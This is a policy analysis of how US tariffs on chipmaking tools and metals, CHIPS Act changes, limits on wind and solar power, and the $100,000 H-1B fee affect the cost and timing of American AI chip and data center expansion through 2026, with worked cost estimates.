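The ordinary US duty on chipmaking machines is zero. The White House memorandum that exempted servers from the April 2025 tariff also exempted heading 8486 of the tariff schedule, which covers chipmaking and wafer-making machines and their specialized parts. An ASML machine could therefore be imported free of that tariff.

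The memorandum does not list heading 9031, which includes optical instruments for inspecting wafers, among its exemptions, so importers probably paid tariffs on them. American toolmakers also paid tariffs on the steel, aluminum and Chinese electronics used in their machines, as the National Foreign Trade Council complained. A company that assembled a tool in Oregon could owe tariffs on the parts even though a finished tool from the Netherlands was exempt.

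It is less certain how much tool importers have paid in tariffs since the IEEPA tariffs ended in February 2026. The April exemption ended with those tariffs, so tools needed a new exemption to avoid the temporary tariff that followed and the forced-labor tariffs of July. They would need another to avoid the Section 301 tariffs that USTR proposed in November.

Section 232 is the more direct threat, because the chip investigation also covered tools. In his January 2026 proclamation in the Federal Register, Trump accepted the finding that tool imports threaten national security and mentioned advanced lithography and etching tools as equipment that the country cannot make in sufficient quantity. But he left tools out of the 25 percent tariff and only reserved the option of taxing them after trade negotiations. *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth*, from the technology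 policy think tank ITIF, mistakenly describes the January tariffs as covering chip machinery too.

The trade deals of 2025 offer foreign toolmakers some protection from tariffs, though less than they first appeared to. In July, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen listed semiconductor equipment among the goods that would face no tariff on either side (Export Compliance Daily 2025). By August it was no longer on the list (German Marshall Fund 2025). The final joint statement caps tariffs on European semiconductors at 15 percent, but it is not legally binding (Tidey and Fortuna 2025), and it is unclear whether "semiconductors" includes the machines that make them. Japan's deal set the same general rate of 15 percent, according to the broadcaster DW. If Trump imposes tariffs on tools, Dutch and Japanese ones could plausibly face a rate of 15 percent, or possibly 25 percent if the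 caps do not apply.

### What the industry told the Commerce Department

In comments from May 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that each percentage point of duty on manufacturing inputs would add 0.64 percent to the cost of building a fab. The National Foreign Trade Council wrote that the proposed tariffs would raise companies' capital costs by 5 to 25 percent, but did not explain the range. By the association's estimate, a 25 percent increase would require a duty of about 39 percent, either from one very high tariff or from several tariffs on the same machine.

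TSMC warned that tariffs on chipmaking tools could raise costs, delay construction and threaten the viability of its new fabs, according to Taiwan News. Intel asked for tariff relief on chip equipment made overseas, while TSMC asked the government to exempt existing investments and extend the tax credit, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

These companies would pay the tariff, so they have an interest in making it look expensive, and the association did not show how it calculated the 0.64 figure. The figure is still believable, because it implies that inputs subject to duty make up 64 percent of a fab's cost, and equipment and building systems together account for most of that cost. It is probably too high for a fab that buys many tools made in the United States.

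The association preferred a chip trade agreement with allied countries to any tariff. If Trump insisted on a tariff, the association wanted him to phase it in as new fabs opened, refund it on exported goods and avoid charging several tariffs on the same product. Trump's January chip tariff barred such stacking, which the equipment and materials trade group SEMI (2026) welcomed, but it did not include refunds.

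### What a tool tariff would add to the cost of a fab

According to Gizmochina (2025), TSMC was spending $65 billion on its first three fabs in Arizona, or about $21.7 billion each. The table applies the association's ratio to one such fab, then repeats the calculation assuming that half of the equipment is American and duty-free.

| Share of fab cost that pays duty | Added cost at 15% | Added cost at 25% |
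|---|---|---|
| 64% | 9.6%, or $2.1 billion | 16%, or $3.5 billion |
| 32% | 4.8%, or $1.0 billion | 8%, or $1.7 billion |

Suppose the fab produces 30,000 wafers a month and its owner spreads the added cost over five years, the usual depreciation period for chipmaking equipment. In the higher case, a 15 percent duty adds about $1,200 per wafer, and a 25 percent duty adds about $1,900. If a wafer yields 50 working dies (the individual pieces of silicon) and an AI chip uses two of them, the tariff adds $46 to $77 per chip. Nvidia's best chips sell for $30,000 or more, so the added cost would barely affect AI developers.

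A US tariff on chipmaking tools would lower TSMC's return on its Arizona fab. TSMC makes similar wafers in Taiwan without paying the tariff, so it could not easily charge customers more for wafers made in Arizona. According to CSIS, a fab for older logic chips costs 10 percent more to build in the United States than in Taiwan and 35 percent more to run, even after subsidies. A 15 percent duty on tools could roughly double the difference in construction cost. The tariff would therefore do harm mainly by changing where companies build fabs.

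### The larger tax credit

The tax law of July 4, 2025 raised the federal credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent of the investment, for fabs and equipment that enter service after 2025. A company subtracts the credit from its tax bill or receives it as a payment. If the whole cost of a fab qualifies, and any tariff counts as part of the price of a tool, the cost to the owner changes as follows:

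| Policy | Cost before credit | Cost after credit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: 25% credit, no tool tariff | 100 | 75 |
| 35% credit, no tool tariff | 100 | 65 |
| 35% credit, 15% tool tariff | 109.6 | 71.2 |
| 35% credit, 25% tool tariff | 116 | 75.4 |

The larger credit would offset a tool tariff of up to about 24 percent, even using the industry's own estimate of the tariff's harm. Without a tool tariff, the credit saves the owner of a $21.7 billion fab about $2.2 billion. Actual savings are somewhat smaller because land and offices do not qualify and the metal tariffs make construction more expensive. Still, as of December 2026, the tax law had helped fabs more than tool tariffs had hurt them.

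The Semiconductor Industry Association had supported a bill that would raise the credit's rate to 35 percent and extend the credit by four years. Congress adopted the higher rate in the July law but not the extension, so under that law a company had to begin construction by December 31, 2026 to qualify. The deadline gave companies a strong reason to break ground in 2026 but left fabs begun later without the credit.

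### Changes to CHIPS Act money

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip factories and $11 billion for research. Trump asked Congress in March 2025 to repeal it. Congress did not, but the Commerce Department changed the terms on which it spent the money.

In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government about 10 percent of its shares for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military, so Intel received no additional public money. Intel was short of cash, and the deal helped by providing the $5.7 billion sooner and with fewer construction milestones, but its shareholders gave up part of the company for what had been a grant. The deal also gave Intel more freedom to postpone construction. Intel had already delayed its first Ohio fab to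 2030 or 2031, and it made few of the chips that train frontier models, so the deal had little immediate effect on the supply of AI chips.

The same month, Lutnick took back $7.4 billion in research funds from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The center was supposed to give companies and universities shared access to expensive equipment, and three months earlier the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked for strong funding for it. The Commerce Department kept the money for other chip research. In December 2025 it agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American startup developing a light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography. If xLight succeeds, it could reduce US dependence on foreign lithography technology, but that would take years. Taking back the funds interrupted the center's work immediately, though the effect on commercial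 chips would also take years to appear.

### Tariff relief in return for investment

The administration has also offered chipmakers relief from chip tariffs if they build in the United States. Under a January 2026 deal with Taiwan, a Taiwanese company building an American fab may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of Section 232 tariffs during construction. After the fab opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that plans a fab for 30,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 75,000 a month during construction and 45,000 afterward. With the 30,000 made at the finished fab, the company could still supply 75,000 a month without paying the tariff.

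That allowance has been worth little so far because Trump has taxed only a narrow group of chips. It would matter much more under the wider chip tariff that officials were preparing, for which Lutnick has promised similar relief. ITIF points out that officials had left open major questions about who would qualify and how large the relief would be. ITIF wants companies that build data centers to qualify as well as those that build fabs.

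Tariff relief on imported chips encourages a chipmaker to build in Arizona, while a tariff on tools discourages it. If Trump adopted both, the net effect would depend on the rates. A chipmaker with a large American market could gain more from tariff-free chip imports than it lost on tools, but a smaller company that exports most of its output would mainly face higher construction costs.

### Why little of this affects compute before 2028

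An American fab takes over three years on average from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than one in Taiwan, according to CSIS. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites a McKinsey finding that some American projects take more than 50 months, while fabs in East Asia have reached volume production 28 to 32 months after construction began. A company that decided to build because of the July 2025 tax law could therefore expect its first chips in late 2028 at the earliest, and probably in 2029 or later.

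A tool tariff could act faster than the tax credit, because chipmakers install tools late in a fab's construction. In May 2025 TSMC had one Arizona fab in operation and another almost finished, and had just started building a third. A sudden tariff would raise the cost of equipping the two unfinished fabs, and TSMC might delay some orders. But a company that has spent billions on a building has good reason to finish it, especially when customers cannot get enough chips.

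An earlier effect is most likely in memory. Memory prices rose 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITIF. In July, SEMI (2026) warned that constraints on the inputs for chipmaking equipment could slow fab expansion and tighten the world's memory supply. Expanding an existing American site can take up to three years, less than building a new fab, so higher tool costs could affect an expansion sooner. But most advanced memory comes from fabs in Asia, whose owners don't pay American tariffs on tools. The United States makes only about 2 percent of the world's advanced memory, and the Semiconductor Industry Association expects that share to reach 12 percent by 2035.

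Tariff uncertainty has not visibly reduced tool purchases worldwide. ASML reported that tariffs made some customers more uncertain in 2025, but its sales of advanced lithography machines still grew that year. American fabs are more exposed to this uncertainty than global sales suggest, because their owners may need ten years or more to earn back the investment, and tariff policy has changed several times in two years.

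If a tool tariff led TSMC to build its next fab in Taiwan instead of Arizona, AI would not necessarily slow down, because the fab could open a year and a half sooner and produce chips at lower cost. As long as trade with Taiwan continues, AI developers may get more compute from the fab that opens first. But the United States would lose a source of supply that could survive a blockade of Taiwan. That loss would be serious because TSMC expects the finished Arizona site to provide about 30 percent of its capacity for its most advanced chips, according to TrendForce.

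## Metal tariffs, electrical equipment and limits on wind and solar power

Even a company that imports its servers duty-free needs a building, cooling and electricity to run them. In 2025 the government put tariffs on the metal used in data centers and on much of the equipment that supplies their power, and it made wind and solar farms harder to build. The tariffs add only a few percent to the cost of an AI data center. A power shortage is the bigger threat, because servers bring in no revenue until they have electricity.

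### What a data center costs apart from its computers

Everything in a data center except the computers costs about $10 million per megawatt, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that CSIS cites. A 100-megawatt site therefore needs about $1 billion of construction, cooling and power equipment. By Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the whole site costs about $3.8 billion, which leaves about $2.8 billion for servers and networks. *Here's why tariff shock could hit AI's data center boom* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an investment analyst who put parts other than chips at a quarter to a third or more of the cost, which is consistent with these figures.

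Much of the $1 billion pays for equipment that moves electricity and heat. Power arrives from the grid at high voltage, which a large transformer lowers. Switchgear, a set of heavy switches and breakers, sends the power to different parts of the site, where smaller transformers lower the voltage again. Batteries and diesel generators supply power during outages. Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, and pumps, heat exchangers and refrigeration machines carry it outside. All of this equipment contains a lot of steel, aluminum or copper.

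### The tariffs and what they cover

The US imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum in 2018, but some countries had duty-free quotas and importers could apply for exemptions. Trump ended the quotas and exemptions in March 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Impact of US Tariffs and Trade Policy on Data Centers* (2025), and then raised the rates and extended the tariffs to more products.

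| In force from | Change |
|---|---|
| March 12, 2025 | 25% on steel and aluminum from all countries |
| June 4, 2025 | Both rates rise to 50% for most countries |
| August 1, 2025 | 50% on copper products such as wire and pipe, but not on refined copper |
| August 18, 2025 | 407 more product codes, including transformers, taxed on their steel and aluminum content |
| April 6, 2026 | Tariffs apply to a product's full value, at 50%, 25% or 15% |
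| June 8, 2026 | Steel racks added at 25%; home air conditioning cut to 15% |

CSIS dates the doubling of the steel and aluminum tariffs to April 2025, but the proclamation that ordered it, *Adjusting Imports of Aluminum and Steel Into the United States* (Federal Register, 2025), took effect on June 4.

The April 2026 revision changed how importers calculate the duty. Previously, a transformer importer paid 50 percent on the value of the steel and aluminum inside and the ordinary country tariff on the rest. Under the Federal Register's *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026), importers pay a single rate on the whole price. The rate is 50 percent for structural steel, steel pipe and bare copper wire, according to the product lists in the White House's *Annex I-A* (2026), and 25 percent for air-conditioning machines, pumps, heat exchangers, insulated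 cable and most smaller transformers. *Annex III* sets a temporary 15 percent rate for liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, enough for roughly 10 megawatts, and for dry ones above 500 kilovolt-amperes. Many of the machines on these lists are exempt if metal makes up less than 15 percent of their weight, the National Law Review reported, but transformers and pumps are far above that threshold.

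Trump also removed some goods from the metal tariffs in April, including computer parts and metal furniture. CSIS counts server racks among the excluded goods. The exclusion may have lasted only two months for racks imported empty, because the June proclamation added steel racks to the tariffs. *The June 2026 Section 232 metals update* (Fritz 2026) estimates that this addition costs importers $0.9 billion a year, though much of that surely falls on warehouse shelving.

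Complete switchgear, battery backup systems and large diesel generators are not on the metal lists. The lists also omit the product code for large water chillers, but they include air-conditioning machines and the compressors, pumps and heat exchangers that go into many cooling systems, so CSIS is only partly right that cooling systems are not listed. According to CSIS, even cooling systems made in the United States contain 30 to 60 percent imported parts. Similarly, importers pay a 25 percent metal tariff on an empty metal switchgear cabinet but none on finished switchgear. As with chipmaking tools, this favors foreign assembly.

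The revision lowered tariffs on large transformers. Suppose metal makes up 40 percent of a transformer's value and the rest faced a 15 percent IEEPA tariff in late 2025. The total duty was then 50% × 40% + 15% × 60%, or 29 percent, compared with 15 percent from April 2026. Tariffs on cooling equipment rose. Imports from Mexico, the largest supplier, faced an effective tariff rate of roughly 8 percent in late 2025, according to *Trump Makes Changes to Metals Tariffs, Creates Uncertainty Across HVAC Products* (2026) by HARDI, a trade group for heating and cooling distributors. For air-conditioning machines subject to the new 25 percent rate, the tariff is about three times as high. The cut in June was mainly for equipment used in homes.

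The administration defends the metal tariffs as protection for industries that the country would need in a war. In the April proclamation, Trump credited them with raising the share of American steelmaking capacity in use from about 72 percent in 2017 to 77 percent, and the share for aluminum from 39 to 50 percent. Those gains cover nine years, so they are weak evidence for the effect of the 2025 increases. A revival of aluminum would also have a drawback for AI developers, because a new smelter could use as much electricity as a large data center.

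### A 100-megawatt example

The metal tariffs probably add 1 to 3 percent to the cost of a 100-megawatt AI data center. The table uses June 2026 tariff rates. Its import shares for steel, transformers and pumps come from CSIS, and it applies the pump share to all cooling equipment. The spending figures and the import share for cable are assumptions, because published cost breakdowns rarely list metal goods separately.

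| Goods | Spending | Imported share | Tariff | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural steel, pipe and other steel | $80 million | 26% | 50% | $10.4 million |
| Insulated cable | $60 million | 50% | 25% | $7.5 million |
| Transformers | $40 million | 80% | 20% (mix of 15% and 25%) | $6.4 million |
| Cooling equipment | $200 million | 45% | 25% | $22.5 million |
| Total | $380 million | | | $46.8 million |

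The duty is 4.7 percent of the $1 billion for the building and its equipment, but only 1.2 percent of the $3.8 billion for the whole site. If the site also uses $250 million of switchgear, batteries and generators, half of it imported with a 10 percent country tariff, total duties rise to $59 million, or 1.6 percent of the $3.8 billion.

Domestic producers may raise their prices too. If every American seller in the table raised prices by the full tariff, the extra cost would be $113 million, or 3 percent of the site's cost. That is an upper limit, since domestic producers compete with one another. Part of the steel tariff predates 2025, so the increase over the policies of January 2025 is smaller. S&P Global (2025) forecast in May 2025 that tariffs could raise the price of American-made power transformers by 4.5 percent, with larger increases for imported ones.

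An increase of 1.2 to 3 percent would add $33 billion to $80 billion to McKinsey's $2.7 trillion projection. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, an August 2025 commentary, put the cost of current and proposed tariffs at $75 billion to $100 billion over five years, which is plausible as a high estimate. The worst case in the later CSIS brief, in which costlier components add "hundreds of billions of dollars", is much harder to believe. Only about $930 billion of the $2.7 trillion is for things other than computers, and tariffs would have to raise the price of all those things, including labor and land, by more than 20 percent to add even $200 billion.

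Experience since 2025 also suggests that companies can tolerate the higher prices. In April 2025 Scott Bickley, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, told Goldman that uncertainty about tariffs would probably freeze most AI data center investment in the short term. Another analyst, Daniel Newman, relayed a chief executive's view that the building program was "basically tariff-proof". Spending has grown enormously since then, so the chief executive's view was much more accurate than Bickley's.

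### Why a late transformer matters more than an expensive one

A 15 percent tariff on a $4 million transformer that feeds half of the 100-megawatt site costs $600,000. If the transformer arrives three months late, $1.4 billion of servers have no power. Assuming the servers lose their value evenly over five years, they lose $70 million in those three months, more than a hundred times the tariff. The developer also loses the work the servers would have done, such as training a model that a competitor may now finish first.

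Large companies can avoid part of that loss by sending the servers to another building, delaying delivery or running the site on its own generators for a while. They also order transformers years ahead, sometimes before they have chosen a site. A small developer with a single building has fewer options. But even large companies can't keep moving servers if many of their sites are waiting for equipment at once.

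Transformers were scarce well before 2025. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that average waits rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to about 120 weeks in 2024. Utilities were replacing old equipment and connecting new customers, and factories had not kept up. The CSIS commentary cites a National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimate that more than half of the distribution transformers in service, the smaller ones that bring power to neighborhoods and businesses, were over 33 years old. American factories met about a fifth of demand.

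In August 2025, tED magazine's *Trump Administration Increases Tariffs on Certain Transformers* cited an Energy Department figure showing waits of more than 30 months for distribution transformers. The tariff on transformers' metal content began that month, so it could not have caused waits that long. Neither the magazine nor CSIS compares waits before and after the tariffs, and the argument that tariffs lengthened them is based on reasoning about incentives.

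That reasoning is somewhat persuasive. American transformer makers need grain-oriented electrical steel for the cores, and imports of it are subject to the 50 percent tariff. The added cost leaves them less money to expand. A foreign maker with a full order book may also prefer a customer in Europe or the Gulf, whose government doesn't tax the sale. But the tariff also protects new American factories. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025, though demand was so strong that it might have built the plant without the tariff. The plant can't shorten waits before 2028, when it should open.

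The lower rate for large transformers may also expire too soon to help new buyers. It rises to 25 percent after December 31, 2027, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*. A company that orders a large transformer in December 2026 and waits 30 months will receive it in mid-2029 and pay the higher rate. The cut therefore mostly benefits buyers who placed their orders before Trump announced it.

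### Limits on wind and solar power

While the transformer shortage mainly affects the connection between a data center and the grid, the limits on wind and solar affect how much power the grid can supply, because these plants made up most of what developers were building. In early 2025 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, reported that solar farms and batteries made up about four-fifths of the generating capacity that companies planned to add that year.

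In a memorandum of January 20, 2025, Trump closed federal waters to new wind leases and told agencies to stop approving onshore and offshore wind projects while they reviewed the rules. Even a wind farm on private land can need federal approval, for example if its turbines might kill eagles or interfere with aircraft. On July 15 the Interior Department, which manages federal land and waters, began requiring its top officials to sign off on dozens of routine steps in wind and solar projects. Such a review can delay a project without rejecting it, so its effect is hard to measure.

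On August 22 the Interior Department halted construction of Revolution Wind, a 704-megawatt offshore wind farm for Rhode Island and Connecticut. Apricitas describes the project as nearly complete at the time. A federal judge in Washington let work resume on September 22. On December 8 another federal judge, in Massachusetts, struck down the January pause on wind approvals. Two weeks later the department suspended five offshore wind farms under construction, including Revolution Wind, on national security grounds. By early February 2026 judges had allowed work on all five to continue.

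Together those five projects can produce nearly 6 gigawatts. The largest, at 2.6 gigawatts, is off the coast of Virginia, the state with the country's biggest cluster of data centers. If it averaged 40 percent of its maximum output, it would generate about 9 terawatt-hours a year. According to Apricitas, annual commercial electricity use in Virginia grew by 24 terawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025, mostly because of data centers, so this wind farm could supply more than a third of the increase. The court rulings saved most of the five projects' power for the grid, after some months of delay. They help less with projects that had not started, because investors who have seen the government stop a nearly finished wind farm will want a higher return before paying for the next one.

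Congress made the change with the largest projected effect when it limited federal tax credits for wind and solar power. The credits had covered 30 percent or more of the cost of many solar farms. Developers could instead claim a credit for each unit of electricity a plant produced. Under the law of July 4, 2025, a wind or solar project qualifies only if construction began by July 4, 2026 or if it enters service by the end of 2027. Projects that began in time generally have four years to finish. Batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal plants kept their credits for longer. Wind developers also pay the metal tariffs, at 50 percent on steel towers and 25 percent on turbines, blades and hubs.

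The REPEAT Project, an energy modeling group at Princeton University, estimated in July 2025 that the law would reduce new wind and solar capacity by roughly 70 gigawatts by 2030 and 300 gigawatts by 2035. Most of the loss comes after 2030 because developers hurried to start projects before the deadline. The estimates depend on assumptions about gas prices, demand and how fast companies can build, and they exclude the effects of the Interior Department's reviews.

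Wind and solar plants produce about 30 percent of their maximum on average, so the lost 70 gigawatts of capacity would have supplied about 21 gigawatts. That is close to the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need by late 2027. AI data centers won't necessarily lose that much power, because existing gas plants can run for more hours and companies will build other plants in place of some of the missing ones. The grid is also most likely to run short on winter mornings and summer evenings, when solar panels without batteries contribute little.

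### Gas and coal in place of wind and solar

The administration replies that data centers need power at every hour, which gas and coal plants can supply but wind and solar farms can't. Many AI developers have turned to gas. xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis because the grid could not supply enough power in time, and OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas plant. By autumn 2025, EIA had raised its forecast for gas and coal capacity that year and cut its forecast for renewables, according to Apricitas. Faster federal permits also help such projects.

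The Energy Department has also kept old plants open. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to keep running. The plant has a capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts. The department has since renewed the order and issued similar ones for an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania and for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado. Those plants have a combined capacity of about 4 gigawatts. They would have closed under the policies of January 2025, so keeping them open adds to supply relative to those policies. But most of them are far from the largest data center projects, and some are old enough to break down often.

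By late 2025, GE Vernova, the largest American maker of gas turbines, had sold nearly all of its output through 2028. A company that wants a large gas plant and has no turbine on order may therefore wait until 2029 or later, while a solar farm can take less than two years to build once it has its permits and grid connection. The metal tariffs also add a 25 percent duty to gas turbines of up to 5 megawatts and generators with gas engines, which data centers use to avoid relying on the grid.

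If gas can fill the gap, AI developers will hardly notice the cost. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $610 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. A 10 percent price increase would add about $61 million a year to a project that cost $38 billion to build. The same increase would affect households and factories much more.

If gas can't make up for the missing wind and solar power, some data centers will open late. The risk is greatest for sites due around 2029 and later, when the wind and solar projects that qualified for tax credits start to run out and new gas turbines are only beginning to arrive. The limits on wind and solar probably made little difference to data centers that opened in 2025 and 2026, because most of the power plants that supply them were already running.

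## The $100,000 H-1B visa fee

AI companies also recruit many of the people who design and train their models from abroad. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas. The largest AI laboratories could easily afford it, and most of the foreigners they hire were probably exempt, so the fee is unlikely to have slowed them much. It was a bigger threat to startups and universities. A judge struck the fee down in June 2026, but the government has proposed a replacement that would also cover foreigners who have just graduated from American universities.

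### How the H-1B works

An employer applies for an H-1B on the worker's behalf and must pay at least the usual wage for that job in that area. The visa normally lasts three years, and the employer can extend it to six. Companies can get 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Each March, companies register the people they want to hire, and the government holds a lottery if there are more people than visas. Companies whose candidates are selected can file full petitions from April for jobs that start in October. In 2025 companies submitted 343,981 valid registrations, about four for every visa.

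Universities, their affiliated research institutes and some other nonprofit and government laboratories are exempt from both the cap and the lottery, so when one of them gives up on a hire because of the fee, no other employer gets an extra visa. When a company subject to the cap decides that a worker isn't worth the fee, another company can use the visa, so the total number of new workers may not fall.

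Until 2026, salary did not affect the odds in the H-1B lottery. In the proclamation that created the fee, printed in the Federal Register, Trump also ordered a rule to favor highly paid workers. Since March 2026, each registration has received one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the salary reaches for that occupation and region. The change helps AI laboratories, since a researcher earning $400,000 a year will almost always reach the top level. It helps startups that pay partly in shares less, because shares generally don't count toward the official wage.

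### Who paid and who was exempt

Before September 2025, employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for an H-1B (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump's $100,000 fee was a one-time charge on each new petition for a worker outside the United States. Employers did not owe it when they renewed a visa, hired someone who already had a valid H-1B, or kept a foreign student who switched to an H-1B without leaving the country.

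*Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery*, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that about 60 percent of lottery registrations were for people abroad. It reconstructs the pool of registrations for the 2024 fiscal year and compares the workers who would be subject to the fee with those who would be exempt.

| | Subject to the fee | Exempt |
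|---|---|---|
| Master's degree or higher | 11.5% | 63.8% |
| Doctorate | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Previously on a student visa | 3.5% | 75.7% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 83.3% | 60.5% |
| Average age | 34.2 | 29.4 |
| Average pay offered | $105,938 | $117,040 |

By these figures, about one in six registrations for people with doctorates would incur the fee. The data cover all industries, and a laboratory that recruits heavily in Europe or Canada would owe it on a larger share of its registrations. Still, a company that mostly hires new PhDs from American universities would rarely pay it.

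Companies could also use other visas. The O-1, for people with extraordinary ability, has no annual cap and suits a researcher with well-known papers. The L-1 lets a company transfer someone who has worked for a year in one of its foreign offices, so a laboratory could hire an engineer in London and bring them to San Francisco a year later. The fee most affected good engineers abroad who were not yet well known and whose prospective US employer had no foreign office.

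Companies could also avoid the fee by hiring H-1B workers from other companies. A startup could pay $100,000 to bring in an engineer and lose that person a year later to a competitor that had paid no fee. This risk gave companies less reason to pay the fee, especially if they could not match a large laboratory's salaries.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could waive the fee for a worker, a company or a whole industry if the hiring was in the national interest and posed no threat to the country's security or welfare. The administration could have exempted every AI company with one decision. Instead, immigration officials announced in October 2025 that they would grant waivers only in extraordinarily rare cases. One condition was that no American was available for the job.

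### The court rulings and the proposed replacement

In December 2025 a federal court in Washington upheld the fee against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber appealed. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled against the fee in a case brought by 20 states, finding that it was a tax Congress had never authorized the president to impose. On July 24 the appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling while the government appealed, because the administration had not shown that it was likely to win.

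Trump nonetheless extended the fee on September 18, 2026, by a year, to September 21, 2027 (Kulkarni 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*). *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the renewed fee as blocked in court. By early October 2026, a federal judge in California had also thrown out the policies that agencies used to collect it, because the agencies had not followed the required rule-making procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). The fee was blocked at that point, but a higher court could still revive it.

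The June ruling came too late to undo some of the harm. The fee was in effect during the March 2026 lottery, and a company that decided then not to register an engineer abroad could not do so after the ruling. Its next chance is the March 2027 lottery, for a job starting that October.

On August 25, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a second fee on a different legal basis. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual cap. It would end the exemption for people already in the country, but universities would no longer have to pay.

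| Hire | September 2025 fee | August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires an engineer from abroad | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| A company gets an H-1B for a foreign graduate already in the country | None | $103,265 |
| A university hires a researcher from abroad | $100,000 | None |
| A company renews a visa or hires another company's H-1B worker | None | None |

The department would charge the new fee on top of all others. If an appeals court restored the 2025 fee, a company could owe $203,265 for one engineer from abroad.

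The department calculated the fee by dividing the roughly $8.8 billion it says the government spends each year on immigration by the 85,000 visas under the cap, according to *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Elizabeth Ricci, an immigration lawyer, told Osmonbekov that this fee has a better chance in court than the first because the department is using its own power to set fees and asking for public comments. But handling one petition surely costs far less than $103,265, so employers could adapt Sorokin's objection and argue that charging them for the rest of the immigration system is also a tax.

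The 30-day comment period ended in late September. The department cannot collect the fee until it publishes a final rule. If it does so before April 2027, the fee could apply to the next group of lottery winners.

### How many hires a fee would prevent

The Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that an employer pays the 2025 fee only if the worker is worth it over six years. Spread over that period at the study's 3 percent discount rate, $100,000 comes to about $18,500 a year. That is 17 percent of pay for the average worker subject to the fee, but less than 4 percent for a researcher earning $500,000.

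The study's result depends on whether companies pay H-1B workers less than comparable Americans, and economists disagree about whether they do. If they don't, a company would pay the fee only for someone it values far above the salary it offers, and employers would pay for 30 percent of the registrations subject to the fee. If companies do save on wages, those savings help cover the fee, and the share rises to 56 percent. With exempt workers included, 58 to 73 percent of all registrations would still reach the lottery.

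The March 2026 lottery provides a rough check on the projections. Companies submitted 211,600 registrations, 62 percent of the previous year's number and within the projected range. If 60 percent of registrations would normally be for people abroad, and the whole decline came from that group, employers registered about 36 percent as many workers abroad as they normally would. That is closer to the study's lower figure. But the new lottery, which gave poorly paid workers less chance of a visa, started at the same time, so the fee probably didn't cause all of the decline.

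Registering a worker also costs much less than the fee, which a company owes only after it wins the lottery and files a petition. A company could register an engineer abroad in March 2026 and wait to see how the courts ruled. Raymond reported in July that few employers had paid, so employers probably paid the $100,000 to bring in far fewer people from abroad than the 36 percent figure suggests.

Institute for Progress' *Survey of Companies and Universities on $100K Duty* (2026) asked 50 large and experienced H-1B users what they would have done if a broader $100,000 fee had applied in the 2024 fiscal year. The hypothetical fee covered every first H-1B petition, including those by universities and for people already in the country. Nine companies and seven universities responded to the think tank, which favors more skilled immigration. Fifteen of the 16 expected to file fewer petitions. The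 median expected cut was 77.5 percent among companies and 99 percent among universities, and twelve respondents expected many of the jobs to stay unfilled in the United States.

Sixteen answers are too few for a precise estimate, and employers who would owe a fee have reason to exaggerate its effects. Some answers are also inconsistent. For example, the one respondent who expected to fill most or all of the jobs anyway put the share at 10 percent. The August 2026 proposal exempts universities, so only the companies' answers apply to it. It would charge companies for nearly all the same hires.

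The survey and the Penn Wharton study differ on whether companies would still use all 85,000 visas under the proposed fee. If employers were willing to pay for 30 percent of the 343,981 workers they registered in 2025, they would register about 103,000, enough to fill the cap. If registrations fell by 77.5 percent, they would register only about 77,000. The fee would mainly change who gets a visa in the first case, but would also reduce the number of foreign workers in the second.

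The department expects companies to keep using every visa. It estimates that the fee will cost employers $74.9 billion over ten years, which equals 85,000 fees a year discounted at 3 percent. Osmonbekov reports that the department also defends the fee as a way to encourage companies to hire Americans. Ricci points out that these aims conflict, since a company pays no fee if it hires an American instead.

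### What the fee costs an AI laboratory

If Anthropic hired 100 people from abroad in a year and paid the fee for each, it would pay $10 million. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, at the rate Epoch AI reported for the third quarter of 2026, so the fees would equal 0.025 percent of its compute spending. If one of the 100 found a way to save 0.1 percent of that compute, Anthropic would save $40 million a year, four times the total fees.

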